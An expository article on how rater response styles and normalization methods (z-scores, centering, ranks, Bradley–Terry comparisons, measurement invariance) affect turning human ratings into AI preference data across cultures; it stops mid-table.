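# Normalizing Likert and numerical ratings across participants and cultures before turning them into preferences for AI

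## How a rating becomes a preference, and what normalization changes

Companies that build AI systems ask people to judge their systems' responses, and governments, researchers and some of the same companies ask the public how AI should behave. Many of the answers are ratings, such as a number from 0 to 100 for a chatbot's response or a label like "agree" for a proposed rule. People use these scales differently, so one person may give 90 to any decent response while another almost never goes above 60. Normalization is any rescaling of ratings meant to make them comparable between people, groups or occasions. It can remove differences in how people use the scale, but it can also remove differences of opinion, and we can't tell from the ratings alone which it has removed.

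A participant might read three responses to one question and score them 95, 90 and 85. Developers often convert such scores into pairwise comparisons, which record only which of two responses the person prefers, and discard the numbers. They then train a reward model on these comparisons to give any AI response a single score, and adjust the chatbot until its responses score higher. Engineers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe the assumptions behind it: that the person holds a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining many people's answers recovers a true signal.

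A developer can also fit the reward model directly to the ratings, without turning them into comparisons, by minimizing the squared difference between the predicted score and the one the person gave. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) considers this method alongside training on pairs and shows that a small squared error also limits the error in predicting which response wins. The organizer of a public consultation may average the ratings by country, without training a model, and report that one country's public approves of a policy more than another's. Normalization matters much more for some of these uses than for others.

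### Scales and response styles

A Likert scale is an ordered set of labelled answers, most often five or seven, usually running from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A numerical scale asks for a number, commonly from 0 to 10 or 0 to 100, and many surveys now present it as a slider with words only at the ends. Minusa, Matsumura and colleagues (2024) note that health researchers long used sliders to follow one patient over time, where a person's consistent habits in using the scale do little harm. Smartphones made sliders easy to administer, and researchers began using them to compare people. These habits, called response styles, do affect comparisons between people, and the same ones appear on sliders as on labelled scales, despite the slider's finer steps.

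A response style is a tendency to answer in a certain way regardless of the question. *Response Styles in Survey Research* (Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, 2013) lists eight of them and describes how each affects the data. Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, which raises a person's average. *Standardization in psychological research* (Fischer and Milfont, 2010) gives the example of someone who agrees with both "I am out-going in social settings" and "I am shy when being around people". Extreme response style is the tendency to choose the end points of the scale, which widens the spread of the answers. Midpoint style is the tendency to choose the center, which narrows the spread and pulls the average toward the middle.

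Scale-use heterogeneity is the broader term for all differences between people in the number they give to the same underlying judgment, whatever the cause. *Overcoming scale usage heterogeneity* (Rossi, Gilula and Allenby, 2001) describes how market researchers often found that some customer survey respondents used only the middle of the scale and others only the top or the bottom. It warns that these habits can bias correlations and regressions computed from the answers.

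### Two models of scale use

The usual model for numerical ratings is a straight line:

rating = offset + slope × judgment + noise

The offset moves all of a person's ratings up or down, and the slope sets how far they spread. Acquiescence shows up mainly as a high offset, extreme responding as a steep slope and midpoint responding as a shallow one. The definition of "judgment" differs between papers. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the number that the average respondent would give to the same thing. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applies the same equation to ratings of AI responses in PRISM, a public dataset with participants from 75 countries, and uses the output of a shared reward model as the judgment.

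People differ a lot in how they use rating scales. Benjamin and colleagues asked about 3,350 American online workers questions designed to have the same true answer for everyone, such as how dark a circle is, and estimated each person's offset and slope. They measured the offset near 60 on the 0–100 scale because people who crowd the top of a scale have both a high starting point and a shallow slope, and measuring at zero mixes the two. A person one standard deviation above the average offset gave ratings about 8 points higher. The slopes of 95% of people fell between 0.4 and 1.6, so a difference that the average person reports as 10 points would be reported as 4 points by someone at the low end of that range and 16 by someone at the high end. Noise was larger still, with a standard deviation of about 16 points for a single answer.

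It is unclear whether a straight line is good enough for converting one rater's scale to another's. In the same data, one group's ratings plotted against another's fell close to a line. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) found that about 36% of respondents wanted to report in a perfectly linear way and that most others departed from it only mildly, with demographic traits explaining very little of the variation. Those results come from questions about people's own lives and from simple visual judgments. In a paper on peer review, *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, Wang and Shah (2018) doubt that real miscalibration is so simple, and assume only that each reviewer's score rises with the paper's true quality. Under that assumption, one reviewer's 0.2 may match another's 0.1 while the first reviewer's 0.3 matches the second's 0.9. A straight line through those two pairs would convert the first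 reviewer's 0.4 to 1.7, on a scale that ends at 1.

Labelled answers need a different model because respondents can't choose a point between two labels. The threshold model treats each judgment as a point on a continuous scale, which each person divides into segments, one for each label. A five-point scale has four cut points between segments. If one person's cut points are at 20, 40, 60 and 80, a judgment of 70 becomes "agree". If another person's are at 10, 25, 50 and 65, the same judgment becomes "strongly agree". A person with an extreme response style has cut points close to the center, so even a judgment slightly away from neutral gets a label at the end of the scale.

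The two models converge as the rating scale becomes finer. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) considers people whose cut points are evenly spaced between their own lowest and highest thresholds. As the number of categories grows, their answers approach a straight line between those two thresholds and are flat outside them. The linear model is therefore a fair approximation on a 0–100 slider, away from the ends. It is much rougher with five labels, and treating the labels as the numbers 1 to 5 also assumes that the steps between them are equal.

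### What ratings alone cannot reveal

Suppose participant A scores three responses 95, 90 and 85, and participant B scores the same three 60, 40 and 20. A may like all three while B mildly likes only the first, or they may agree completely. If they agree, both could judge the responses at 77.5, 65 and 52.5 on the average person's scale. With an offset of 64 and a slope of 0.4 for A, and an offset of −64 and a slope of 1.6 for B, the linear model then gives exactly the six ratings above.

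No statistical method can determine from the six numbers which of these accounts is correct, and more ratings of the same kind would not help. If we add a constant to all of a person's judgments or stretch them by some factor, we can adjust the offset and slope to produce the same ratings. Ratings alone therefore cannot separate a person's offset from their general level of approval. Benjamin and colleagues call this the fundamental identification problem of scale use. Solving it requires outside information, such as answers about something known to be the same for everyone.

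Outside information can at least make one account more plausible. For A and B to agree completely, each one's use of the scale would have to differ from the average by 28 points at the 60 mark, about three and a half standard deviations in the American sample. This estimate covers only rating habits that apply to all kinds of question, and people may have others specific to AI responses. Still, a gap this wide probably includes some real difference of opinion, which the common normalizations remove entirely.

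### The normalizations, applied to A and B

Fischer and Milfont sort the methods by the statistic used (mean, standard deviation or both) and by where it comes from (the person, the group or the whole culture). The table applies the main methods to A and B, along with two that use a person's extremes or ranks. In the last row, A and B are the only two participants from their country.

| Normalization | Formula | A | B | What it deletes |
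|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | rating | 95, 90, 85 | 60, 40, 20 | Nothing |
| Mean-centering | rating − person's mean | +5, 0, −5 | +20, 0, −20 | The person's level |
| Z-score | (rating − person's mean) ÷ person's standard deviation | +1.22, 0, −1.22 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 | Level and spread |
| Stretching to own range | (rating − person's minimum) ÷ (person's maximum − person's minimum) | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0 | Level and range |
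| Within-person ranks | position in the person's own order | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | Level, spread and relative distances |
| Centering by country | rating − mean of all ratings from the country | +30, +25, +20 | −5, −25, −45 | The country's level |

Mean-centering targets acquiescence, and the z-score also targets extreme and midpoint response styles. Z-scoring makes A's and B's ratings identical. It keeps the order of the three responses and the relative distances between them, but removes each rater's level and spread. The figure of 1.22 comes from dividing by the number of ratings when computing the standard deviation; software that divides by one less gives +1, 0 and −1.

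The linear model shows what z-scoring assumes. Without noise, a person's mean rating equals the offset plus the slope times their mean judgment, and the standard deviation of their ratings equals the slope times the standard deviation of their judgments. Subtracting the mean rating and dividing by the standard deviation of the ratings cancels the offset and slope exactly, leaving the judgment minus the person's mean judgment, in units of the standard deviation of their judgments. The z-score therefore removes differences in scale use, but it makes ratings comparable across people only if everyone approves equally on average and distinguishes equally sharply between good and bad. Benjamin and colleagues object to the method because it confounds differences in scale use with true differences in the answers. The objection is stronger when participants rate different items, because a person's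 mean then also depends on which items they happened to see. If someone happened to see three excellent responses, z-scoring subtracts some of that excellence from their ratings.

Dividing by a small standard deviation can magnify noise. A participant who scores three responses 91, 90 and 89 also ends up with z-scores of +1.22, 0 and −1.22, although single answers in Benjamin and colleagues' survey fluctuated by far more than two points. A participant who gives every response the same score has a standard deviation of zero and no z-score, so researchers have to decide whether to drop that person or record zeros.

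Stretching ratings to a person's own range is more fragile, since that person's highest and lowest ratings determine where all the others fall. It is easy to confuse with the percent of maximum possible score, a harmless method Fischer and Milfont describe, which uses the lowest and highest points *of the scale*. That formula turns a 4 on a five-point scale into 75 for everybody, so it changes the units but removes no differences between people.

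Converting scores to ranks discards the most information because it keeps only their order. Scores of 95, 90 and 20 become 1, 2, 3, and so do scores of 95, 25 and 20, although the second response is close to the first in one set and close to the last in the other. However, ranks do not require the linear model, only the assumption that higher means better. *ReasonEdit* (2026), a project on the automatic evaluation of image edits, rejected z-scores for its 1–5 ratings because the ratings were discrete and far from a bell curve. It replaced each score with its percentile among that annotator's own scores, adjusting for ties, then averaged the percentiles across annotators and mapped the result onto a bell curve. This produces smooth training targets whose spacing comes partly from the chosen curve.

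Centering by country leaves A far above B because it subtracts the same number from both. If A and B had come from different countries, the same formula would have subtracted 90 from A's ratings and 40 from B's, giving the same result as mean-centering. The version in the table removes a country's general tendency to rate high or low but keeps its preference for one response over another. A stricter version subtracts the country's mean separately for each item, which makes every country's average on every item zero.

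### What a comparison keeps

None of the normalizations in the table changes the order in which one person ranks the responses. A's ratings yield three comparisons (first over second, first over third, second over third), and B's yield the same three, before and after each one, because any increasing function keeps the larger of two numbers larger. For reward models, Raj states that rescaling a model's scores by a line with a positive slope, even a different line for each rater, cannot change how often the model picks the response that the rater preferred.

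The standard way to turn comparisons into rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which statisticians have long used to rank players from the results of their matches. It gives each response a reward *r* and makes the chance that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 depend only on the difference:

P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives this formula from a model of human choice. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the true value of each response and picks the response with the higher total. The difference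 between the two biases varies from case to case and follows a logistic distribution, which resembles a normal distribution with heavier tails. A bias that an annotator applies equally to both responses cancels out. Adding the same constant to every reward cancels out too, so the data determine only the differences between rewards.

This is a strong argument for asking people to compare, or for converting each person's ratings into comparisons, since both remove every offset without anyone having to estimate it. But they also remove strength of feeling. A's ratings of 95 and 90 count as one win, and so do B's ratings of 60 and 20.

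The invariance no longer holds when nearly equal ratings count as ties. The basic Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for "equally good", a limitation listed in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), so a developer who converts ratings to comparisons has to decide how to handle equal scores, and often nearly equal ones. The tie threshold is the smallest difference between two ratings that counts as a preference. With a threshold of 10 points, B still supplies three comparisons, but A supplies only one, the 95 against the 85. With a threshold of one standard deviation after z-scoring, both supply three. Rescaling before applying the threshold therefore affects how many comparisons each person contributes, and a threshold in raw points favors people who use the whole scale. Labelled scales have a built-in threshold, because two judgments that fall between the same cut points receive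 the same label.

Normalization can reverse comparisons between different people's scores. If only A had rated the third response and only B the first, the raw scores would put the third ahead by 85 to 60, but the z-scores computed from each person's full set would put the first ahead by +1.22 to −1.22. Scores from different people can still carry information when compared, although many researchers conclude that only each person's ranking is usable. Wang and Shah proved this for two reviewers who are each randomly assigned one of two papers, so that neither ranks anything. Choosing the higher-scored paper with a probability that grows with the gap in scores picks the better paper more often than a coin toss would, however badly calibrated the reviewers are. If one reviewer is always lenient, that reviewer's paper always scores higher, but it leads by more when it is also the better paper.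 The advantage can be tiny, and it depends on random assignment. Wang and Shah also quote John Langford, a program chair of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2012, who tried the usual remedy of normalizing reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful".

### Reward sizes and averages

Normalization changes the result when the calculation uses the rating values themselves. A reward model fitted by squared error to participants A and B's raw ratings learns their averages, 77.5, 65 and 52.5, which neither participant gave. Fitted to the z-scores, it learns +1.22, 0 and −1.22. The order is the same, but under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 12.5 makes the first response almost certain to beat the second, while a lead of 1.22 gives it a 77% chance.

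How much this matters depends on how the developer uses the reward model. Sun and colleagues argue that the order of the rewards is enough, since the aim is to pick the good response out of several candidates, and they are right for that use. Raj points to training methods that also use the sizes of the rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on pairs without a separate reward model, has a loss that depends on the difference between two rewards. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning method, uses the scores to set the size of its updates. In these methods, two sets of rewards that rank responses identically can change a chatbot by different amounts. Size also matters when a developer adds up separate scores for, say, helpfulness and safety, because the score with the wider spread dominates the sum.

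Normalizing ratings can change how responses rank when scores are averaged across people. Suppose A scores three responses 95, 90 and 85, while B scores them 20, 40 and 60. The raw averages are 57.5, 65 and 72.5, so B's favorite wins because B spreads the scores more widely. Converting each person's scores to z-scores before averaging leaves the three responses tied. In this sense, choosing a normalization means choosing how much weight each person's judgment gets.

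Normalization has a larger effect on comparisons between countries. Suppose A's and B's original scores are typical of their countries, so the countries' average ratings are 90 and 40. Mean-centering and z-scores both give every person an average of zero across the items they rated, so every country's average is also zero. Double standardization, a method from cross-cultural psychology that Fischer and Milfont review, rescales scores first within each person and then within each culture, so all countries end up with the same average on each item. Quoting the psychologist Hicks, Fischer and Milfont write that scores centered within a person are "not comparable with" those of other individuals. In their example, standardizing the body measurements of a mouse and an elephant, each against its own size, can make the mouse's tail appear longer than the elephant's.

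Within-person centering preserves only each country's profile, meaning which responses its people rate above or below their own average. That may be enough for a developer who has to choose among the three responses. But mean-centering replaces the 40 with a zero, and a consultation needs the 40 to determine whether people in B's country find any of the three acceptable.

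## Response styles in cross-national surveys and the cost of removing them

Removing a country's average rating does no harm if the average reflects only how people there use the scale. Researchers in marketing, management and psychology have studied national differences in scale use for decades. They agree that the differences exist, but their estimates of how large they are vary widely, mainly because it is hard to measure a habit of agreeing without also measuring what people agree with.

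### Measuring the habits of a country

Researchers usually measure response styles by counting answers. In *Rating versus ranking*, Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues (2009) asked students in 16 countries to rate the importance of 18 features of a job, such as high earnings or friendly colleagues, on a five-point scale. Each student's acquiescence score was the share of their answers above the midpoint, and their extreme-response score was the share at either end of the scale. Overall, 68% of answers were above the midpoint, 21% were on it and 10% were below it. Of all answers, 28% were at one of the two ends.

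The countries differed clearly on these measures, but individuals within each country differed more. The published test statistics imply that country accounts for 10% to 20% of the variation in acquiescence among students, depending on how many of the 1,965 answered in their own language. If scores are normally distributed, a random student from a country one standard deviation above the average country in acquiescence has only about a 70% chance of agreeing more often than a random student from a country one standard deviation below. A single correction for everyone in a country would therefore be wrong for many people.

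This kind of count also includes opinions. Few students consider good pay unimportant, so much of the 68% is probably sincere.

*Response styles in marketing research* (Baumgartner and Steenkamp, 2001) examined five response styles, including careless or random answering, in large representative samples of consumers from 11 European Union countries. It found that the bias in a country's score depends on the questionnaire as well as on the respondents. Acquiescence matters most when few statements are reverse-scored, because then little offsets the extra agreement. The bias also depends on how far the average answer lies from the midpoint. Extreme responding pushes an average of 4 on a five-point scale up and an average of 2 down, but has little effect on an average of 3.

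Facts from outside the survey can help separate response habits from opinions. Van Herk, Poortinga and Verhallen (2004), in *Response Styles In Rating Scales*, studied six European countries and found more acquiescence and extreme responding in the Mediterranean countries than in the northwest. The ratings also did not match national consumer statistics or what respondents reported doing, which is better evidence of a response habit than high ratings alone.

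The management researcher Anne-Wil Harzing compared response styles in 26 countries in a 2006 study, which she summarizes in *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2017). Southern Europeans and most Latin Americans agreed with survey items more than northern and western Europeans did. Respondents in China and Hong Kong favored the middle of the scale and avoided the ends, while those in India and Malaysia did nearly the reverse. Japan had the lowest acquiescence and the highest rate of midpoint answers of any country in the study.

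Studies comparing East Asians with North Americans often find the same preference for the middle. In 1995, Chen, Lee and Stevenson found that Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the midpoint more often than Canadian and American students did. But response styles vary within East Asia. Courtright and Pashupati, in *Lost in translation?*, describe a survey company's study of 20,000 people in 10 countries, in which Japanese respondents again avoided the extremes while Chinese respondents were among the more extreme, contradicting Harzing's result for China.

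One likely reason for such contradictions is that response styles vary with the form of the question. Reynolds, Diamantopoulos and Simintiras (2006), in *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons*, found that national differences in style were not stable across question formats. *Individual and culture level components of survey response styles* (2016) found that different kinds of people acquiesce when respondents compare themselves with short portraits of other people than when they use a Likert scale, although extreme responding changes less. A correction estimated from an attitude survey may therefore fail when applied to ratings of chatbot responses. But some habits carry over between very different questions. He and van de Vijver (2016), in *Response styles in factual items*, found a general response style even in yes-or-no answers about facts, which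 varied across countries much as the one in Likert answers did.

### How much of a country's average is habit?

Fischer, Fontaine and colleagues (2009), in *An Examination of Acquiescent Response Styles in Cross-Cultural Research*, tried to isolate acquiescence by combining country averages from 18 questionnaire measures on unrelated subjects, such as anxiety, self-esteem, fairness at work and the qualities of leaders. If a country scores high on all of them, the most likely common cause is a tendency to give high answers.

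The average correlation between the measures was only 0.096, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.046 to 0.146. If a national response style alone linked the measures and affected them all equally, it would account for about a tenth of the variation in country averages on each. This may be an underestimate. Fischer and colleagues note that errors in the published averages could weaken the correlations. Some of the questionnaires, including the self-esteem scale, also mix positive and negative statements, so acquiescence partly cancels out.

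The tendency to give high answers was small, but it varied systematically between countries. Across 41 countries, a combined index of this tendency correlated at −0.55 with human development and at −0.63 with one measure of democracy, so people in less developed and less democratic countries tended to give higher answers. Fischer and colleagues speculate that high answers may be a form of compliance.

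International polls often find more optimism about AI in developing countries than in rich ones. Acquiescence would push the results in the same direction, so it could explain part of the gap, though an effect as small as the one in these data would be unlikely to explain a large gap.

### The reference-group effect

Response styles can make countries appear to differ when they do not. In 2002, the psychologist Steven Heine and colleagues described a different problem, which they called the reference-group effect. People judge themselves against those around them, so respondents in different countries answer the same question by different standards, which can hide real differences between the countries.

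Suppose people in one country are much more cautious about new technology than people in another. If a typical person in each country rates the statement "I am cautious about new technology" by comparing themselves with friends and colleagues, both will answer "about average", and both countries will end up at the middle of the scale. In Heine's research, experts on the cultures agreed that East Asians were more collectivist than North Americans, but ordinary questionnaires did not show this difference. The expected differences grew when the researchers told participants which group to compare themselves with.

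Rescaling cannot restore a difference that respondents have already left out of their answers. This problem is probably worst for questions about oneself, such as whether one is knowledgeable about AI. It should matter less when people choose between two chatbot responses, because they can see both. But ratings of how "polite" or "direct" a response is still depend on local standards.

### Three corrections and their costs

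The best-established correction for acquiescence is to design the survey with equal numbers of positive and negative statements, then reverse the scores of the negative ones. Suppose a respondent is neutral about AI, but acquiescence adds one point to every answer on a five-point scale. The respondent gives a 4 to both "AI will improve my life" and "AI will make my life worse". Reversing the second answer turns it into a 2, so the average is 3, which matches the respondent's neutral view.

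Balanced statements would also allow a simple test of whether high AI optimism in some countries is partly acquiescence. Real optimism raises agreement with the optimistic statement and lowers agreement with the pessimistic one, while acquiescence raises both. But balancing does not correct extreme responding. It also requires true opposites, and Harzing and colleagues warn that words seen as opposites in one country may not be opposites in another. Balancing is also hard to apply to ratings of AI responses, because "how good is this response?" has no natural negative version that people would answer independently.

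Researchers can also compute an index of each person's response style and include it as a covariate in a regression, which then compares people from different countries who have the same index. This works only if the index comes from questions unrelated to the opinion under study. Fischer and colleagues found that average ratings across a list of human values, which some researchers had used as an acquiescence index, correlated at 0.70 with feeling obliged to stay with one's employer. They conclude that such an index probably measures motivation as well as habit, and that researchers should build it from questions on many topics. *Using Item Response Theory to Measure Extreme Response Style in Marketing Research* (de Jong, Steenkamp and colleagues, 2008) instead measures extreme responding with a more elaborate statistical model, which it applies to 12,506 consumers in 26 countries.

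Within-person centering is easier because it needs no extra questions, but it removes more. The table shows how people in three countries rate the same three proposals for AI on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Country | Average ratings | Overall mean | After centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8, 7, 9 | 8 | 0, −1, +1 |
| Q | 6, 5, 7 | 6 | 0, −1, +1 |
| R | 6, 5, 10 | 7 | −1, −2, +3 |

P and Q end up with identical ratings whether P's were two points higher because of acquiescence or real enthusiasm, so the ratings can no longer show any difference in overall approval. Using each person's mean over these same three ratings as a covariate would have the same effect.

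Country R illustrates a less obvious problem with centering. Its people rate the first two proposals exactly as people in Q do, but rate the third three points higher. That higher rating raises R's average, so after centering, R appears less favorable than Q to the first two proposals, and its lead on the third shrinks to two points.

The questionnaire in Harzing's *Does Language Influence Response Styles?* (2004) covered cultural values, reasons for choosing courses and features of an ideal job. Harzing standardized the answers on each topic separately, because standardizing over the whole questionnaire would have let answers on one topic affect scores on another. However, this also removes any difference in how much people value each topic overall.

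Harzing and colleagues report Ronald Fischer's warning, from his 2004 review of standardization, that researchers should not standardize without a theoretical reason to think that differences in averages are bias. Harzing and colleagues add that the method suits questionnaires covering many different subjects, because a person's average over a few related questions may simply reflect their opinion. Most AI consultations, however, ask about one subject. And if response habits account for only about a tenth of the variation in country averages, as in Fischer's data, centering removes far more real difference than bias.

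Asking people to rank options removes the need to correct for response styles, but like the correction, it loses information about how much people like the options overall. In a second survey, Harzing and colleagues gave MBA students short management problems with seven possible solutions and asked them to rank the best three. Countries grouped into familiar cultural regions more clearly on these rankings than on ratings. Response styles could not show up in the rankings because every student had to choose a first, second and third place and leave the other four blank, but this also meant that a student who disliked all seven solutions had no way to show it.

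### Ratings of AI-generated music

Spanio, Zampini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste—sound correspondences in AI-generated music*, applied these methods to music generated by an AI model. They adapted MusicGen, a text-to-music model, to produce clips meant to sound sweet, sour, bitter or salty. In an online experiment, 361 people in Japan, Argentina and Italy rated clips from 1 to 5 on twelve descriptors, including the four tastes, emotions such as "happy" and "sad", and "hot" and "cold".

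Spanio and colleagues used the mean of each person's 36 ratings as an index of acquiescence and the share of 1s and 5s as an index of extreme responding. The mean was 2.69 in Japan, 1.98 in Argentina and 1.97 in Italy. The share of extreme answers was 26% in Japan and nearly half in the other two countries. The reported test results imply that country accounts for about 43% of the variation in people's ranks on acquiescence and 21% on extreme responding. These are large differences, but they leave most of the variation within countries.

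Spanio and colleagues then converted each person's ratings to z-scores and refitted their statistical model. The F statistic for country, which compares the variation between countries with the unexplained variation, fell from 436 to 0.002. They conclude that most of the difference in rating levels came from scale use. But the drop isn't evidence for this, because the z-scores set every country's average to zero whatever caused the differences. The F statistic for participants' music-listening experience also fell, from 31.6 to 0.03, and that doesn't show that experienced listeners merely use the scale differently.

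In the refitted model, listeners in different countries still applied different descriptors to the same clips, and these differences were about as large as before. Listeners in Italy and Japan mostly heard rough, dissonant clips as sour, for example, while those in Argentina heard them as bitter. This difference can't come from a habit of giving high or low ratings to everything.

A person's mean rating is a doubtful measure of acquiescence here, because participants judged how strongly a quality was present rather than whether they agreed with a statement, and people can sincerely hear more or fewer qualities in a piece of music. The measure does have some support, since the twelve descriptors include opposites and Japanese participants gave higher ratings to both positive and negative emotions. Someone who rates the same music both happier and sadder than others do may well be using the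 scale differently.

The index of extreme responding has a related problem. In Argentina and Italy, the mean was near 2 and nearly half of all answers were at the ends of the scale, so at least three-quarters of the extreme answers must have been 1s. A 1 for "angry" presumably means that the listener heard no anger. Many 1s could therefore reflect a judgment that most of the descriptors did not fit, which would both lower the mean and raise the share of extreme answers.

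The Japanese result also conflicts with Harzing's 26-country study, in which Japan had the lowest acquiescence. Acquiescence may change with the task, or the mean may reflect what people heard. The Japanese participants were also on average 15 years younger than the Argentines. Spanio and colleagues acknowledge that their correction was simple and recommend tests of measurement invariance, which check whether a questionnaire works the same way in each country.

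In a separate task, participants used a slider to choose between a clip from the adapted model and one from the original. Argentine and Italian participants slightly preferred the adapted model, while Japanese participants showed no preference. Acquiescence is a poor explanation of the difference because the task included no statement to agree with. A habit of staying near the middle could have weakened a Japanese preference, but the Japanese average leaned, if anything, slightly toward the original model.

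### Turning survey answers into training pairs

Response styles can also enter AI training through surveys that were not about AI. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) built a preference dataset from the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. It selected 100 people from each of 20 countries and kept 41 groups of questions about how people ought to live. A language model received each person's answers and demographic details and wrote everyday questions the person might ask an AI, each with one response the person would prefer and one they would not. This produced about 500,000 training examples. *PLURAL* does not correct for response styles at any stage.

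Acquiescence cancels out when a person compares two responses directly, but the people surveyed never saw the pairs in PLURAL. The language model infers from their survey answers which response each person would prefer. If acquiescence turns a person's "disagree" into "agree", the preferred and rejected responses swap places.

The dataset deliberately includes controversial opinions, such as the view that men should have more right to a job than women. In a country where people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out, the data would contain more arguments for that view than people's real opinions justify. How often this happens is unknown. The language model receives several related answers at once, which may help it identify what a person values most. Survey questions that ask people to choose from a list also leave less room for acquiescence.

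Converting the ratings into pairs loses most of the information about how strongly people hold their opinions. The instructions tell the language model to "take sides" and write a strong argument for each position, so "agree" and "strongly agree" can produce equally forceful pairs. This removes some of the effect of extreme responding, but also real differences in conviction. A midpoint answer, which Japanese respondents often give, favors no clear side, so the language model may have to invent one.

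To check whether the dataset preserved differences between countries, Agarwal and colleagues trained a classifier to guess which of five countries each of 500 people came from. It was right 89.4% of the time when given the original survey answers and 78.0% when given the generated pairs, compared with 20% by chance. They interpret this as evidence of distinct national values. But a classifier can also recognize a country by how often its people agree or choose the ends of the scale, so the test cannot separate values from response styles. A classifier given only each person's shares of agreeing, middle and extreme answers would show how much response styles contribute.

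They also trained a separate model for each of the five countries and compared each model's answers with national scores from GLOBE, a study of more than 17,300 managers in 62 societies. Training reduced the average error by between 15.7% in Japan and 27.7% in India. Some of this improvement could come from response styles that the two surveys share. Harzing and colleagues report that GLOBE scores based partly on agree-or-disagree questions seem to contain acquiescence, while those based on choices between opposite words, such as assertiveness, do not. The trained models improved on assertiveness too, so shared acquiescence can't explain the whole gain.

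The strongest evidence that the pairs contain real values comes from evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan, who judged which of two responses was more typical of their country's values. The estimated chance that they would pick the trained model's response over the original's was 66%, though the effect was clear only in India and Japan. Training also reduced the differences between countries, whatever their source, and the five models retained only about 18% of the variation in the GLOBE scores.

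Other projects use national survey answers directly as a target. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work that trains models to reproduce each country's distribution of answers. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) tests models against such distributions for 2,088 questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center. If people in a country often choose the midpoint out of habit, a model has to choose it just as often to get a perfect score.

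## Testing whether AI attitude questionnaires mean the same in each country

Indexes of response style describe a person's habits across a whole questionnaire. When several statements concern the same attitude, researchers can also check each statement separately, because people in different countries who share an attitude to AI should on average give the same answer to it. Measurement invariance is the property that a questionnaire relates to the underlying attitude in the same way in every group. Researchers usually test for it with a factor model:

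answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error

Researchers can't observe the attitude directly, so they use the model to estimate it from how people's answers to several statements rise and fall together. The intercept is the average answer of people whose attitude is at the zero point, and the loading is how many points that average rises when the attitude rises by one unit. The error covers everything else that affects the answer. The equation resembles the linear model of scale use, except that each statement has its own intercept and loading in each country, whereas in the earlier model each person had one offset and slope for all their ratings.

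Researchers fit the model to all the countries at once and add restrictions in steps. Each step permits a further kind of comparison.

| Level | What must be the same in every country | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which statements measure the attitude | Whether the attitude takes a similar form, but no numbers |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Relationships, such as how steeply the attitude falls with age |
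| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average attitudes |

A fourth level, strict invariance, also requires the errors to have the same variance in every country. *Does strict invariance matter?* (Tse, Lai and Zhang, 2023) shows that scalar invariance is enough to compare the average attitudes the model estimates from scales with a few ordered labels, as long as there are more than two. Comparing plain averages of the answers requires strict invariance.

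### How one statement creates a false gap

Suppose people in countries X and Y rate four statements from 1 to 10, and every loading is 1. The table shows the average ratings in X and in three possible versions of Y.

| Statement | X | Y: same attitude, one higher intercept | Y: same attitude, all intercepts higher | Y: more positive attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will improve my life | 5 | 5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
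| AI will improve my work | 5 | 5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| I will use AI | 6 | 8 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| AI is good for humanity | 5 | 5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Average | 5.25 | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.75 |

Country Y scores half a point above country X in all three versions, but people in Y think better of AI than people in X only in the third. In the first version, a translator may have turned "I will use AI" into "I may use AI", which is easier to agree with. An invariance test can detect this because Y scores 2 points higher than X on that statement and the same as X on the others.

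In the second version, acquiescence adds half a point to every answer. The test cannot detect this, since the answers are identical to those in the last column. Acquiescence produces unequal intercepts only when it affects some statements more than others. Reverse-scored statements help here too, because acquiescence moves their intercepts in the opposite direction.

### Two AI scales with opposite results

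The psychologist Simone Grassini published the AIAS-4, a short questionnaire on general attitudes to AI, in 2023. Respondents rate from 1 to 10 how much they agree that AI will improve their life, that it will improve their work, that they will use it in the future and that it is positive for humanity. Talik, Talik and Grassini (*Measurement invariance of the artificial intelligence attitude scale*, 2025) translated the questionnaire into Polish and compared 511 Poles with the 230 Britons and 300 Americans from Grassini's original study.

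*Mapping AI learning readiness self-efficacy worldwide* (Oksanen, Osma and colleagues, 2026) tested AILRSE-5, a scale that measures how confident people are that they can learn to use AI. Its five statements all begin with "I'm confident in my ability to", and respondents answer from 1 to 7. The comparison of 12 countries on six continents used 13,796 of the 20,173 people sampled, and the rest came from five extra Finnish samples.

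Both teams judged the fit of their models with the same two measures. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model with one in which the statements are unrelated, and a perfect fit scores 1. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the remaining misfit relative to the number of testable restrictions, and a perfect fit scores 0. Under a common rule, a new restriction fails if it lowers the CFI by more than 0.010 or raises the RMSEA by more than 0.015. *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (Bratt, 2025) traces these limits to a 2007 article by Chen, who wanted an alternative to significance tests because they reject models over trivial differences when samples are large.

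| Restriction | AIAS-4, 3 countries: CFI / RMSEA | AILRSE-5, 12 countries: CFI / RMSEA |
|---|---|---|
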